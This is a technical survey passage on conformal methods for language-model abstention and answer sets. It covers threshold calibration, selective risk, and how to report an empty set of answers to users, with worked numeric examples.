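Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, introduced this way of choosing a threshold for single answers. One version of their procedure works as follows:

1. For each calibration question, count how many of ten extra samples match the greedy answer, as Cole and colleagues did. Here the temperature is 0.9, and the model itself judges the matches, with the question in view.
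2. Mark each greedy answer right or wrong.
3. For each possible threshold, count the questions that the system would answer wrongly.
4. Add one to that count and divide by the number of calibration questions plus one. Keep the lowest threshold for which the result is no higher than the target.

Here are ten invented calibration questions, sorted by their number of matches. In each row, the last four columns show what happens if the system answers that question and all those above it.

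| Matches | Greedy answer | Answered | Wrong | Corrected error | Errors among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | right | 1 | 0 | 9% | 0% |
| 9 | right | 2 | 0 | 9% | 0% |
| 8 | wrong | 3 | 1 | 18% | 33% |
| 7 | right | 4 | 1 | 18% | 25% |
| 6 | right | 5 | 1 | 18% | 20% |
| 5 | wrong | 6 | 2 | 27% | 33% |
| 4 | right | 7 | 2 | 27% | 29% |
| 3 | right | 8 | 2 | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | wrong | 9 | 3 | 36% | 33% |
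| 1 | wrong | 10 | 4 | 45% | 40% |

The lowest acceptable threshold is 3 matches for a target of 30%, 6 for 20% and 9 for 10%. With a target of 5%, the system has to decline everything, because even a threshold with no errors has a corrected error of 1/11, or 9%. A 5% target needs at least 19 calibration questions, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

The extra error stands for the new question, whose correct answer is unknown. Suppose someone did know it and chose the threshold using all eleven questions, so that the system answered at most 20% of them wrongly. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the eleven, the system has at most a 20% chance of answering it wrongly. Since the answer is actually unknown, the method counts the new question as an error. That can only raise the threshold, and a higher threshold never adds wrong answers, so the 20% limit still holds.

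This method applies conformal risk control, a general way to keep an expected loss below a target. It requires a loss that can't increase as the threshold becomes stricter. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that allows too many errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions with a wider margin, designed to meet the target for 95% of calibration sets.

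The experiments used Google's Gemini Pro on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. On the puzzles, with a 10% limit on wrong answers and 3,200 calibration questions, the system declined 11.2% of questions and answered 6.5% wrongly when the score was a count of matches. When the score was the probability of the greedy text, it declined 21.9% and answered 8.4% wrongly. The two scores did about equally well on TriviaQA, where answers are short.

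Small calibration sets made the results erratic. With 15 questions, one error gives 2/16, which is above the 10% target, so no errors are allowed. The system declined 58% of the puzzles on average in that case. With 20 questions, the target allows one error, and the system declined 14%.

The guarantee also depends on how the software marks answers as right or wrong. On 100 puzzle answers that the researchers checked by hand, marking by F1 on shared words made 45 mistakes, while a language-model judge made 4. The researchers chose the judge, but estimated that the true error rate could still be up to five percentage points above the measured one, which is a large uncertainty for a system with a 10% target.

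### Errors among all questions or among the answered ones

Conformal abstention limits the joint error rate, which is the fraction of all questions that the system answers wrongly. Selective risk is the joint error rate divided by coverage. With a 5% limit on the joint error rate, up to 10% of the system's answers can be wrong if it answers half of the questions, and up to 50% can be wrong if it answers a tenth of them.

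In the puzzle results, using text probability as the score gave a joint error rate of 8.4%, under the 10% target. But the system answered only 78.1% of the questions, so about 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that selective risk is the more useful quantity because anyone can see whether the system has answered. A user reading an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the declined questions don't help with that. A joint limit makes more sense for someone who processes a fixed batch of questions and bears the loss from each error.

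Selective risk is harder to control because it can go down when the threshold is relaxed. In the table of ten questions, it is 33% at a threshold of 8 and 20% at a threshold of 6, because the two extra answers are both right. The argument for adding one error no longer works, since a stricter threshold may have a higher risk. A program that searches for the lowest threshold that looks acceptable may pick one that did well by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact example in which an earlier method of this kind exceeds its target.

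*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a simple method. The designer fixes a list of K thresholds before looking at the calibration results. For each threshold, the software computes an upper confidence bound on selective risk, then keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the target. Each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that any fails is at most δ. If no threshold qualifies, the software reports that the target is unattainable.

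This guarantee needs more calibration data than the joint one. With a 5% target, 95% confidence and a single threshold, the system needs 59 answered calibration questions with no errors. With ten thresholds, it needs 104. The paper's pseudocode tries every calibration score as a threshold and uses δ for each one instead of dividing δ by the number of thresholds, K. The proof doesn't cover that version, so anyone implementing the method should follow the theorem.

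Wang, Ye and colleagues start from one threshold that separate data have already shown to be safe, instead of testing a whole list. The software then searches a limited number of calibration questions beyond it. The safe threshold produces fewer errors than the target allows, and this margin covers any errors made in the extension. Suppose the target is 10%, there are 1,000 calibration questions, and the safe threshold answers 40% of questions with a selective risk of 5%. Under their formula, the search can extend only 20 questions past the safe threshold, which would raise coverage to about 42%. This guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

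### Choosing coverage first

Xu and colleagues reverse the order by having the designer choose the coverage first, say 40%. The software sets the threshold so that 40% of calibration questions pass, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It then uses the correct answers to calculate a lower bound on the model's accuracy on questions that pass. Suppose the model is right on 500 of 1,000 calibration questions, and 350 of those 500 are among the 400 that pass. Bayes' rule gives an accuracy of (0.7 × 0.5)/0.4, or 87.5%, on the questions that pass.

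Apart from small corrections, this bound is the accuracy on the calibration questions that passed. The derivation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set, 50% here, as its true accuracy, so the bound will be too high if the model happens to do better on that set than it does in general. In the paper's test on one set of simple factual questions, the actual accuracy stayed above the bound across a wide range of thresholds.

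Their other contribution is a new confidence score, which they compute from inside the model instead of by sampling. As a language model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the current token. Part of each layer, the MLP block, is thought to store much of the model's factual knowledge. The method measures three things:

- how much the MLP blocks contribute to the representation
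- how far the representation rotates from one step to the next, since a large rotation can change which token the model favours
- how closely it points in the same direction as representations from questions that the model answered correctly.

A small separate program learns to combine these measurements with the token probabilities. On six datasets with the model Gemma-3-4B, the score's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.44 to 0.75 for semantic entropy. The advantage was large on TruthfulQA (0.86 against 0.44) and small on CommonsenseQA (0.72 against 0.70). Among answered questions, an average of 25.0% of the answers were still wrong, the lowest rate of the methods compared.

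Computing the score requires access to the model's internal numbers, which most commercial providers don't offer. It also requires many labelled questions, since 80% of each dataset was used to build the score and only 10% to calibrate the threshold. The other scores in this comparison had no such training.

### Why some abstention is unavoidable

No method of choosing a threshold can make a weak model accurate unless the model declines some questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 40 of 100 questions and the target for selective risk is 10%. Even with a perfect confidence score, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one, the system could give only the 60 right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. A seventh wrong answer would raise the selective risk to 7/67, or 10.4%, so the system has to decline at least 34 questions.

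For a general formula, let μ be the error rate when the model answers everything, α the target and p the coverage. The system can answer at most a fraction αp of all questions wrongly, so it must decline at least μ − αp of them just to remove the other errors. The fraction it declines is 1 − p, so 1 − p ≥ μ − αp, which rearranges to

fraction declined ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

With μ = 0.4 and α = 0.1, this limit is one third. Neither a better score nor a larger calibration set can lower it, because it follows from arithmetic alone. For the joint error rate, the same reasoning gives a minimum of μ − α, or 30% in this example.

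Kotte states the result for language models and calls the algebra elementary. Kotte credits the underlying theory to Chow (1970), El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), and Franc and colleagues (2023), but refines the result for losses whose maximum, M, is below 1. The minimum abstention rate is then (μ − α)/(M − α), which is higher because declining a question removes less loss.

These are Kotte's figures for a 10% target, averaged over five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

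| Task | Average loss when always answering | Minimum abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data fields | 3.3% | 0% |
| Finding names in news text | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| TriviaQA | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| NQ Open | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Real systems have to decline more than this because their scores don't rank answers perfectly. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of up to 20%. The most successful of three statistical tests found an acceptable threshold for only 80 of them. Agreement between samples was the best score on seven of the eight datasets.

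If a score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all, selective risk is μ at every threshold, and the only way to meet a lower target is to decline everything. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when a model's answers to medical questions went through several rounds of discussion to reach a consensus, final agreement was no better than chance at identifying correct answers. Calibration could certify some of the unanimous answers only after the researchers added other signals, including how the agreement had formed.

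### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that the calibration questions and the new ones come from the same source. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the questions is equally likely. Without it, the new question in the earlier example would no longer be equally likely to be any of the eleven, and the 20% limit would not follow.

Kotte tested what happens when the condition fails by calibrating on one dataset and deploying on another, such as calibrating on TriviaQA and deploying on NQ Open. Selective risk exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 runs. Adjusting the threshold after each result left that count at 14 at every adjustment speed tested. The models' average loss on the new datasets was at least 40%, so meeting the target would have required declining at least a third of the questions.

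A stricter monitor, which declined whenever it couldn't certify the risk, never exceeded the target in these 16 runs. But it needed as feedback the correct answer to every question, including the ones it declined. Kotte proves that a system that gets feedback only on the answers it gives can't guarantee staying within the target at every moment if the questions can change arbitrarily.

A weaker guarantee is still possible with that feedback. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) allow selective risk to exceed the target by an amount that shrinks as the system handles more questions. Their method, ExAUL, starts with 1,000 thresholds and draws one at random for each question. If the system answers, the user marks the answer right or wrong. The method then lowers the chance of drawing thresholds that would have done badly. With a 10% target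 and a long run of questions, it penalizes declining about a tenth as much as a wrong answer.

Feedback on one answer gives information about many thresholds. Suppose an answer has a confidence score of 0.7, the system draws a threshold of 0.6, and the user marks the answer wrong. Every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same wrong answer, so the method penalizes them all. If the system had drawn 0.8, or any other threshold above 0.7, it would have declined to answer and would not have learned whether the answer was right.

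The researchers tested this on GPT-5.4, with feedback from a smaller model. In simulated conversations with a 10% target, selective risk was about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstention. In another test, they mixed TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions dataset. After 60,000 questions, selective risk was 7.0% when Natural Questions made up a fifth of the mix and 13.8% when it made up four fifths, even though the mix stayed constant during each run.

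The 13.8% is consistent with the proof. With 1,000 thresholds, 60,000 questions and 95% confidence, the formula allows selective risk to exceed the target by about 5 percentage points if the system answers everything, and by about 10 if it answers half. The feedback was also imperfect, since the smaller model matched human judgments only 92% of the time.

### Separate thresholds for different groups

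In those mixed tests, selective risk was between 16% and 21% on Natural Questions and between 5% and 7% on TriviaQA. The overall figure can therefore be near the target even when one group of questions has twice that error rate, and a change in the mix of questions can raise it above the target.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measured the second effect by changing the proportions of easy and hard questions after calibration. With a single threshold, the error rate then exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials.

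Their alternative arranges questions in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within each subject. The software calibrates a threshold for each group, dividing the permitted chance of failure by the number of groups. It tests a new question against the threshold for its most specific group first, then tries broader groups in turn, and declines to answer if the question passes none of them. The questions that reach a broader group are harder than average because the easier ones have already passed a more specific threshold, so the software calibrates each broader threshold only on the remaining questions.

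The main test used ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, with a 10% budget. The score was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. The results are averages over 500 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets.

| Model | Error, always answering | Coverage, one threshold | Selective risk, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Selective risk, group thresholds |
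|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

With group thresholds, the selective risk of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded the budget in 500 trials, but coverage was 37 and 22 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. Selective risk was about 2%, far below the budget. According to the formula for unavoidable abstention, Llama-3.1-8B had to decline at least 8% of questions, but it declined 31% with a single threshold and 53% with group thresholds. For Qwen3-4B, dividing the permitted chance of failure accounted for about 11 points of the lost coverage, and calibrating on the leftover questions accounted for most of the rest.

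The single threshold exceeded the budget in 9% to 11% of trials, although it was supposed to in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the confidence bound they used already allows for sample size. A more likely cause is that the software chose the most permissive of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number it had tried. Chance variation in the test questions would also raise the rate.

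The difficulty levels came from the same score as the thresholds, so a "hard" question was one the model was unsure about. When the researchers defined difficulty by a different model's score, the single threshold still failed after the mix changed.

Dividing questions more finely also requires more calibration data. With five groups, a 10% error limit and an overall 5% chance of failure, a group needs at least 44 answered calibration questions with no errors before it can have its own threshold. Smaller groups must use a broader group's threshold, which limits errors only on average across that broader group.

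## Returning a set meant to contain a right answer

A system that can return several answers doesn't have to decline whenever it can't pick one. It can return a set large enough that it probably contains a right answer. Calibration then limits how often the set contains no right answer, just as it limited how often a single answer was wrong. As the votes scatter, most of these methods return more answers, while the half-vote rule returns fewer.

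### Including every answer above a threshold

In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) worked out the smallest sets that can meet such a target. They assume that each question has exactly one correct answer from a fixed list and that a classifier gives every answer a probability. The designer chooses what fraction of sets may miss the correct answer, such as 10%. The sets with the smallest average size then contain every answer whose probability is at least some threshold that is the same for all questions.

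Adding an answer to any set makes the set one member larger, but raises the containment rate in proportion to the answer's probability. Adding the most probable answers first, across all questions, therefore reaches a 90% containment rate with the fewest answers. The threshold is the probability of the last answer added to reach 90%.

The software sets the threshold using the probabilities the classifier gave to the correct answers in a calibration set. With 99 calibration questions and a permitted error of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. By the same reasoning as in conformal abstention, the correct answer to a new question then has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold.

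This rule has the same form as the one from the weighted Hamming loss, but its threshold comes from the permitted error rather than from weights on errors and omissions, so nobody has to decide how bad a wrong inclusion is.

Suppose four answers have shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 includes all four, 0.25 includes two and 0.4 includes none. Which threshold applies depends on the other questions. Imagine 100 questions, of which 90 are easy (the model gives one answer with certainty and is right) and 10 are hard, with these four shares. If the shares are accurate, the results are:

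| Permitted error | Suitable threshold | Set on easy questions | Set on hard questions | Containment rate | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | one answer | empty | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.25 | one answer | two answers | 96% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 0.1 | one answer | four answers | 100% | 1.3 |

### Null regions

Sadinle and colleagues call the inputs that receive an empty set the null region. In the first row of the table, it consists of the ten hard questions. The target allows ten misses in 100, and missing the hard questions keeps the average set smallest, because even the best answer to one of them has only a 30% chance of being right. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so the system can meet its target even though anyone who asks a hard question gets no answer.

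An empty set counts as a miss, so the system gets no credit for declining to answer. Empty sets appear when the permitted error is large or the classes are easy to tell apart, and they can also appear when an input fits none of the classes. Sadinle and colleagues point out that empty sets may mean the designer could set a lower permitted error. In the table, lowering it from 10% to 5% removes every empty set and adds only 0.2 answers per question.

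They offer two ways to fill a null region. The simpler one is to return an ordinary classifier's single best answer whenever the set is empty. In the example, this raises the containment rate to 93% and the average size to 1. But a user whose set would have been empty sees one answer with a 30% chance of being right and doesn't learn that another answer was equally probable. In general, the average size exceeds the smallest average possible without empty sets by at most the fraction of questions in the null region.

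The other way, accretive completion, gives each class its own threshold and lowers the thresholds in small steps, each time choosing the one whose reduction adds least to the average set size. It stops when the thresholds add up to 1 or less. The class probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all be below their thresholds at that point, and no set can be empty. Lowering a threshold never removes an answer from a set, so the containment rate can't fall. In one example with three classes, a single class filled most of the null region. Its threshold fell from 0.99 to 0.206, but the average set size ended at only 1.028.

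If all classes share one threshold, lowering it to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, prevents empty sets, because the most probable class always has a probability of at least 1/K. This doesn't help much with free text, where the number of possible answers has no limit.

Azizi uses a rule for language models that never returns an empty set. It ranks the sampled answers by vote share and includes an answer if the answers ranked above it have a combined share no greater than a threshold. Nothing ranks above the most common answer, so it is always included. With a threshold of 0.5, shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give a set of two answers, a 19–1 split gives one, and 20 different answers give 11. Sadinle and colleagues' rule with the same threshold would return an empty set for the 20 different answers, so greater disagreement can lead to a larger set or an empty one, depending on the rule.

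### Conformal language modeling

A classifier can check every label on its list, but no program can check every possible text. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, therefore calibrated the sampling itself. Their procedure builds a set one response at a time:

1. Sample a response.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to a response already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
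3. After each addition, estimate the confidence that the set contains an acceptable response. Stop if this is high enough. Otherwise, sample again, up to a fixed limit.

The procedure has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and confidence. It tries many combinations of them on calibration questions. For each combination, it tests whether the true miss rate could exceed the permitted level, correcting for the number of combinations tried. With high probability over the choice of calibration set, every combination that passes keeps the miss rate within that level on new questions.

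Quach and colleagues applied this to question answering, summarization and reports on X-rays. In their example, the first two sampled reports describe abnormalities that aren't in the X-ray and the third is acceptable, so the procedure has to continue to the third. They also extended the method to pick out individual sentences that are likely to be correct, which can be useful when the report as a whole isn't correct.

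The similarity test discards repeated responses, so they don't enlarge the set, but varied responses can all be included. The set can be empty if every response fails the quality test. If no combination of thresholds passes calibration, the designer has to reject the task or fall back on a trivial solution. For a classifier, that could be the set of all labels, but a language model has no complete list of possible answers to return.

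### When the right answer is never sampled

Azizi asked the model Qwen3-8B which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses. The reference answer is Amsterdam. Of 50 responses, 36 named Antwerp and 14 named Madrid. A method that chooses among the sampled answers can return either city or both, but none of these sets contains Amsterdam.

Azizi calls a question matchable if at least one sampled answer matches the reference. The containment rate can't exceed the fraction of matchable questions, whatever threshold the designer chooses. With a 90% target and 50 responses per question, Qwen3-8B's containment rate was 81.1% on TriviaQA, 53.3% on PopQA (questions about people and things of varying popularity) and 36.7% on SimpleQA. Each rate exactly equaled the fraction of matchable questions. In a wider test with five models, 97.7% of the sets already held every answer the model had given,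 so they couldn't be enlarged.

The sets were also small, averaging about 1.8 answers on each of the three datasets, so a reader could not tell from their size that SimpleQA was much harder than TriviaQA.

Drawing more responses helps, but each extra response adds less. Azizi compared 5 responses per question with 50 on the 26 combinations of model and dataset where fewer than 90% of questions were matchable at first. The larger sample raised the matchable fraction by 3.0 to 13.8 percentage points, and most of the gain came early. Using a larger model also raised the fraction, from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B over all six datasets, but only from 35.0% to 36.6% on SimpleQA.

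These figures depend on how the software matches answers. When Azizi switched to a different embedding model without adjusting the similarity cutoff, the matchable fraction on TriviaQA rose from 78% to 100% and the average set size fell to 1, because the new embedding model had merged answers that should have been separate. If a containment rate improves after a change in the matching software, the language model may therefore not have improved at all.

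Azizi also tried using a classifier to predict from the question alone whether it would be matchable, so that the system could return sets only for the questions the classifier selected. At a moderate cutoff, it selected 57.8% of questions, of which 73.5% were matchable. At a strict cutoff, it selected 19.2%, of which 83.9% were matchable. The cap also applies within the selected group, so even a system that declined four fifths of the questions could not have reached 90%.

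### Finding out which targets are possible

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* estimates how much of the miss rate, if any, is unavoidable, so that a designer can know this before promising a limit. The method draws 20 responses to each calibration question and counts the questions for which none is acceptable. It then divides this count by one more than the number of calibration questions to get the minimum achievable risk. If the model gave no acceptable response to 200 of 999 questions, the minimum is 20%, and a target of 10% cannot be met.

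For targets above the minimum, the method scores each response and calibrates a threshold on the scores. The score combines the model's token probabilities, the response's average similarity to the other responses, and the size of its group relative to the largest group. The group-size term makes the sets larger when the responses are spread across more answers. If 20 responses split 19–1, the minority answer gets a heavy penalty. If they give 20 different answers, all the groups are the same size, so none gets a penalty.

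The experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six datasets, including medical and financial questions. The sets typically missed targets below the minimum. For targets above the minimum, the containment rate was close to the target or better. Changing the parts of the score affected set size much more than the containment rate. Stricter standards for an acceptable answer raised the minimum, and more samples lowered it, again with diminishing returns.

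The theorem's stated guarantee covers any target at or above the minimum, but the lowest of these are slightly too low for the threshold formula, which adds one error for the new question, as conformal abstention does. With 200 failures in 999 questions, the formula needs a target of at least 20.1%. The difference from the minimum is negligible here, but with only 19 calibration questions it would be five percentage points.

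*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) uses the same observation to decide when to abstain. It first finds how many samples it needs. For each number up to a cap, it counts the calibration questions with no acceptable response and computes a 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate. It uses the smallest number whose bound is within the target, and abstains if the bound is still too high at the cap. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 5% target, at most 38 questions may lack an acceptable response, rather than 50, because the bound allows for sampling error.

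This abstention differs from returning an empty answer to one question. SAFER uses the calibration data to decide whether to abstain before any user asks a question, and the decision applies to every question at that target. If the target is achievable, someone who asks a question the model can't answer still gets a set that contains no warning.

After choosing a sample size, SAFER removes responses to which the model assigned a low probability. It calibrates this filter on the questions that had an acceptable response among the samples, so that the filter removes every acceptable response for at most a fraction β of those questions. If α is the permitted miss rate from sampling, the total miss rate is at most α + (1 − α)β. With α at 5% and β at 10%, that limit is 14.5%.

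On TriviaQA, the measured miss rates at these settings were between 12.5% and 13.8% for the five models. For Llama-3.1-8B, a filter with β at 10% cut the average set from 7.9 responses to 5.5. SAFER also improved on TRON, an earlier method that calibrated the sample size without accounting for questions the model can't answer. With a 3% target for the sampling stage, TRON's miss rate for one model on TriviaQA was above 6%.

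### Estimating what the model has not yet said

Drawing the same number of samples for every question wastes samples on easy questions and draws too few for hard ones. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes generative prediction sets as a method that predicts how many samples are needed to get a correct answer. If each response has a 30% chance of being correct, seven samples give at least a 90% chance of including a correct one. If the chance is 5%, it takes 45 samples. If it is zero, no number is enough, so these methods still need a way to handle correct answers that never appear.

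Noorani and colleagues use the missing mass for this, which is the total probability of the answers that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If many answers have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. Twenty samples split 12–5–1–1–1 give an estimate of 3/20, or 15%. A 9–9–2 split gives zero, and 20 different answers give 100%.

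They also derive an estimate, 2N/t², of how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass, where N is the number of answers seen exactly twice and t is the number of samples. With three such answers in 20 samples, the estimated reduction is 1.5 percentage points. Their method, CPQ, keeps sampling a question until the estimated reduction falls below a threshold chosen to fit an average sampling budget. It therefore draws more samples for questions where new answers are still likely to appear.

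The missing mass describes the model's response distribution, which may not include the true answer. Two of Azizi's questions to Qwen3-8B show this problem. The second asks who directed three films, including *The Last King of Scotland*.

| Question | Votes in 50 responses | Good–Turing estimate | Was the right answer sampled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum of Bags and Purses | Antwerp 36, Madrid 14 | 0% | no |
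| Film director | Kevin Macdonald 48, two others 1 each | 4% | yes |

The estimate is higher for the question that the model answered correctly 48 times. It may well be accurate for both questions, since another response about the museum would probably name Antwerp or Madrid again. Noorani and colleagues derive their sampling rule by assuming that the model's distribution matches the truth. Their guarantee doesn't need that assumption because it comes from calibration on questions with known answers, but a poor estimate of the missing mass makes the sets less informative.

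### A label for everything else

To guarantee a containment rate above the cap, Noorani and colleagues add an "everything else" label, which stands for all the answers the model hasn't given. A set counts as a success if it contains either the correct answer or this label. A system could meet any target by adding the label to every set, so the useful measure is how rarely it needs the label to meet the target.

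CPQ scores each sampled answer at 1 minus its estimated probability and the label at 2 minus the missing mass. The set includes every item that scores at or below a calibrated threshold. The label always scores at least 1 and a sampled answer never scores more than 1, so the label is the last item to enter. A set that includes the label therefore also includes every sampled answer and rules out nothing, which is equivalent to abstaining.

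Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with conformal language modeling and a later variant called SCOPE-Gen. They gave each method the same average number of samples and measured how often its sets had to include the label. The tasks were naming geometric shapes from drawing commands, solving GSM8K maths problems, and reasoning about dates.

| Task | Target | Conformal language modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
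|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

CPQ needed the label least often on every task, though its rate varied a lot between random splits of the data (a standard deviation of 7 to 14 percentage points). The other two methods were also at a disadvantage because they were not designed to use such a label, and Noorani and colleagues had to add it.

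Azizi tested the label in harder conditions, with a 90% target on question sets where the right answer was often missing from all 50 responses. In 24 of the 29 combinations of model and dataset, CPQ's calibration module attached the label to every set. This is probably because a question with no answer seen exactly once, like the museum one, gives the label its maximum score of 2. If more than about a tenth of the calibration questions are like this and don't have the right answer among their responses, the threshold has to rise to 2, and every set gets the label. Azizi used a fixed number of samples, so the result doesn't cover CPQ's adaptive sampling.

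Azizi's alternative is a logistic regression that detects when the right answer is missing. Its 15 inputs include the two largest vote shares, the number of different answers, several measures of entropy, the length of the question and the fraction of refusals. Azizi trained it on the other combinations of model and dataset, then calibrated a threshold for attaching the label. The AUROC in the table measures how well questions with a missing right answer are separated from the rest. Precision is the fraction of labelled sets that really lacked the right answer. The "entropy" row uses the disagreement among responses to the same rewording of a question.

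| Signal | AUROC | Sets with the label | Precision | Containment, counting the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector | 0.780 | 45.9% | 56.9% | 92.4% |
| Entropy | 0.696 | 50.6% | 48.1% | 91.8% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.550 | 87.8% | 37.1% | 98.9% |
| CPQ's calibration module | – | 84.8% | 38.4% | 98.7% |

The Good–Turing estimate was barely better than chance, as the museum example suggests. The learned detector was clearly better, but it labelled almost half of the sets, and about two in five of those labels were unnecessary. Without the label, the sets contained a right answer 65.2% of the time. This rises to 92.4% only because a set with no right answer counts as a success if it carries the label, so the label doesn't give users any more right answers.

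The detector may also do worse on an unfamiliar model. When Azizi excluded the tested model's whole family from the detector's training data, AUROC fell from 0.780 to 0.751. The training data still included the same questions, with other models' responses, so the test doesn't show how the detector would do on new questions.

Passing the difficult questions to a larger model wasn't a substitute for the label. When Azizi used Qwen3-32B as a fallback on PopQA, at most 1.3% of the questions that would otherwise have led to abstention got a set containing the right answer.

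### Reading an empty, small or large set

A set chosen to contain a right answer implies less than a set chosen under the Hamming loss. {Pacific, Atlantic} means that both oceans are correct if it was chosen under the Hamming loss, but only that at least one is probably acceptable if it came from conformal language modeling or SAFER. {Pacific} alone would be a complete success for these two methods on the question about US oceans, even though it leaves out the Atlantic.

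| Returned set | Under the Hamming loss | When the set is meant to contain a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | no answer appears in half of the responses, or most responses are "none" | no candidate passed the threshold, and the set counts as a miss |
| Small | few answers appear in at least half of the responses | the model gave few different answers, or the permitted error is large |
| Large | the responses agree on a long list | the responses disagree, or the permitted error is small |
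| Contains the catch-all label | no equivalent | the right answer may be one the model never gave |

A large set can therefore mean agreement in one system and disagreement in the other. If all 20 responses list the same five members of a band, the Hamming set contains five names, while a method that treats each whole response as a candidate and removes duplicates returns a single list. If each of the 20 responses names a different founder, the Hamming set is empty, but Azizi's ranking rule with a threshold of 0.5 returns 11 names. At most one of those names can be right if the band had a single founder.

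## What to tell the user when no answer qualifies

When no answer qualifies, the program produces an empty set, and a designer has to decide what the program does with it, such as showing the user a sentence or a list, or sending a request to another source. A bad choice can turn a decision not to answer into a false answer.

### "None" and "unknown"

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read old letters and list each patient's drug allergies. For one patient, 8 of 20 responses name penicillin, 7 name amoxicillin and 5 name ibuprofen. No drug reaches half of the votes, so the half-vote rule returns the empty set. If the screen then shows "Allergies: none", it contradicts all 20 responses. (Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, so 15 of them even agree on the family of drugs.)

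An automated pipeline can make this mistake without raising an error, because most programming languages treat an empty list as valid. A program that counts the patient's allergies gets 0, and one that checks a new prescription against the list finds no conflict. If a second language model summarizes the record, it may well write "no known allergies". By then the vote counts are gone, and the record looks the same as that of a patient with no allergies.

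The software can prevent this by sending a status of "answered", "none" or "undetermined" with every set. "None" should need as much support as any other answer, so the software should use it only if enough responses stated that there were no allergies. No response did so here, so the status is "undetermined". Any program that receives a set without a status should stop. Replacing the empty list with a null value gives weaker protection, because a later program may convert the null back into an empty list.

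### Six replies to one question

A user might ask for the birth year of a little-known chemist. Of 20 sampled responses, 7 give 1934, 5 give 1936, 4 give 1931, 2 give 1938 and 2 give 1942. The leading year has only 35% of the votes, so the half-vote rule returns no answer, although 18 of the 20 responses give a year in the 1930s.

"I don't know" is short and hard to misread. It's a good reply when the votes have no pattern, but here it leaves out the decade, which the votes agree on. "I don't know the exact year" is more accurate and at least invites the user to ask for a rough date.

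A list of the five years with their vote counts would suit a historian who can check each year against a register. Most other readers would probably take 1934's 35% share of the votes as the chance that 1934 is right, which it isn't unless someone has calibrated it. A list also looks complete, so readers may assume the right year is on it unless the list includes something like the catch-all label for answers the model never gave.

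A clarifying question helps only if the user has the missing information. Asking which chemist the user means could resolve the disagreement if two chemists share the name, but it wastes the user's time if there is only one. The vote counts don't show whether the name is shared, but the full responses might, for instance if the two that give 1942 describe someone who worked in a different country.

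The system could also give a less specific answer, such as "in the 1930s, but I'm not sure of the year". To find it, the system counts each year as a vote for its decade and applies the half-vote rule again. The 1930s get 90% of the votes, and the Bayes risk falls from 1 to 0.2. Decades have arbitrary edges, though, so ten votes for 1929 and ten for 1930 would look like a split. A flexible range avoids this, but almost any collection of guesses will agree if the range is wide enough. It is safer to fix the levels in advance (year, decade, century) and then check on a calibration set how often the vaguer answers are right. A decade would be enough for a museum label but not for a form that requires a date of birth.

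Searching is probably the best first step for this question, because birth years are usually on record and a search can find evidence that the samples lack. An empty set can trigger the search, so the system searches only when necessary. Falling back on a stronger model is less reliable, since it may not know the year either, and a larger model rarely helped in Azizi's test on PopQA.

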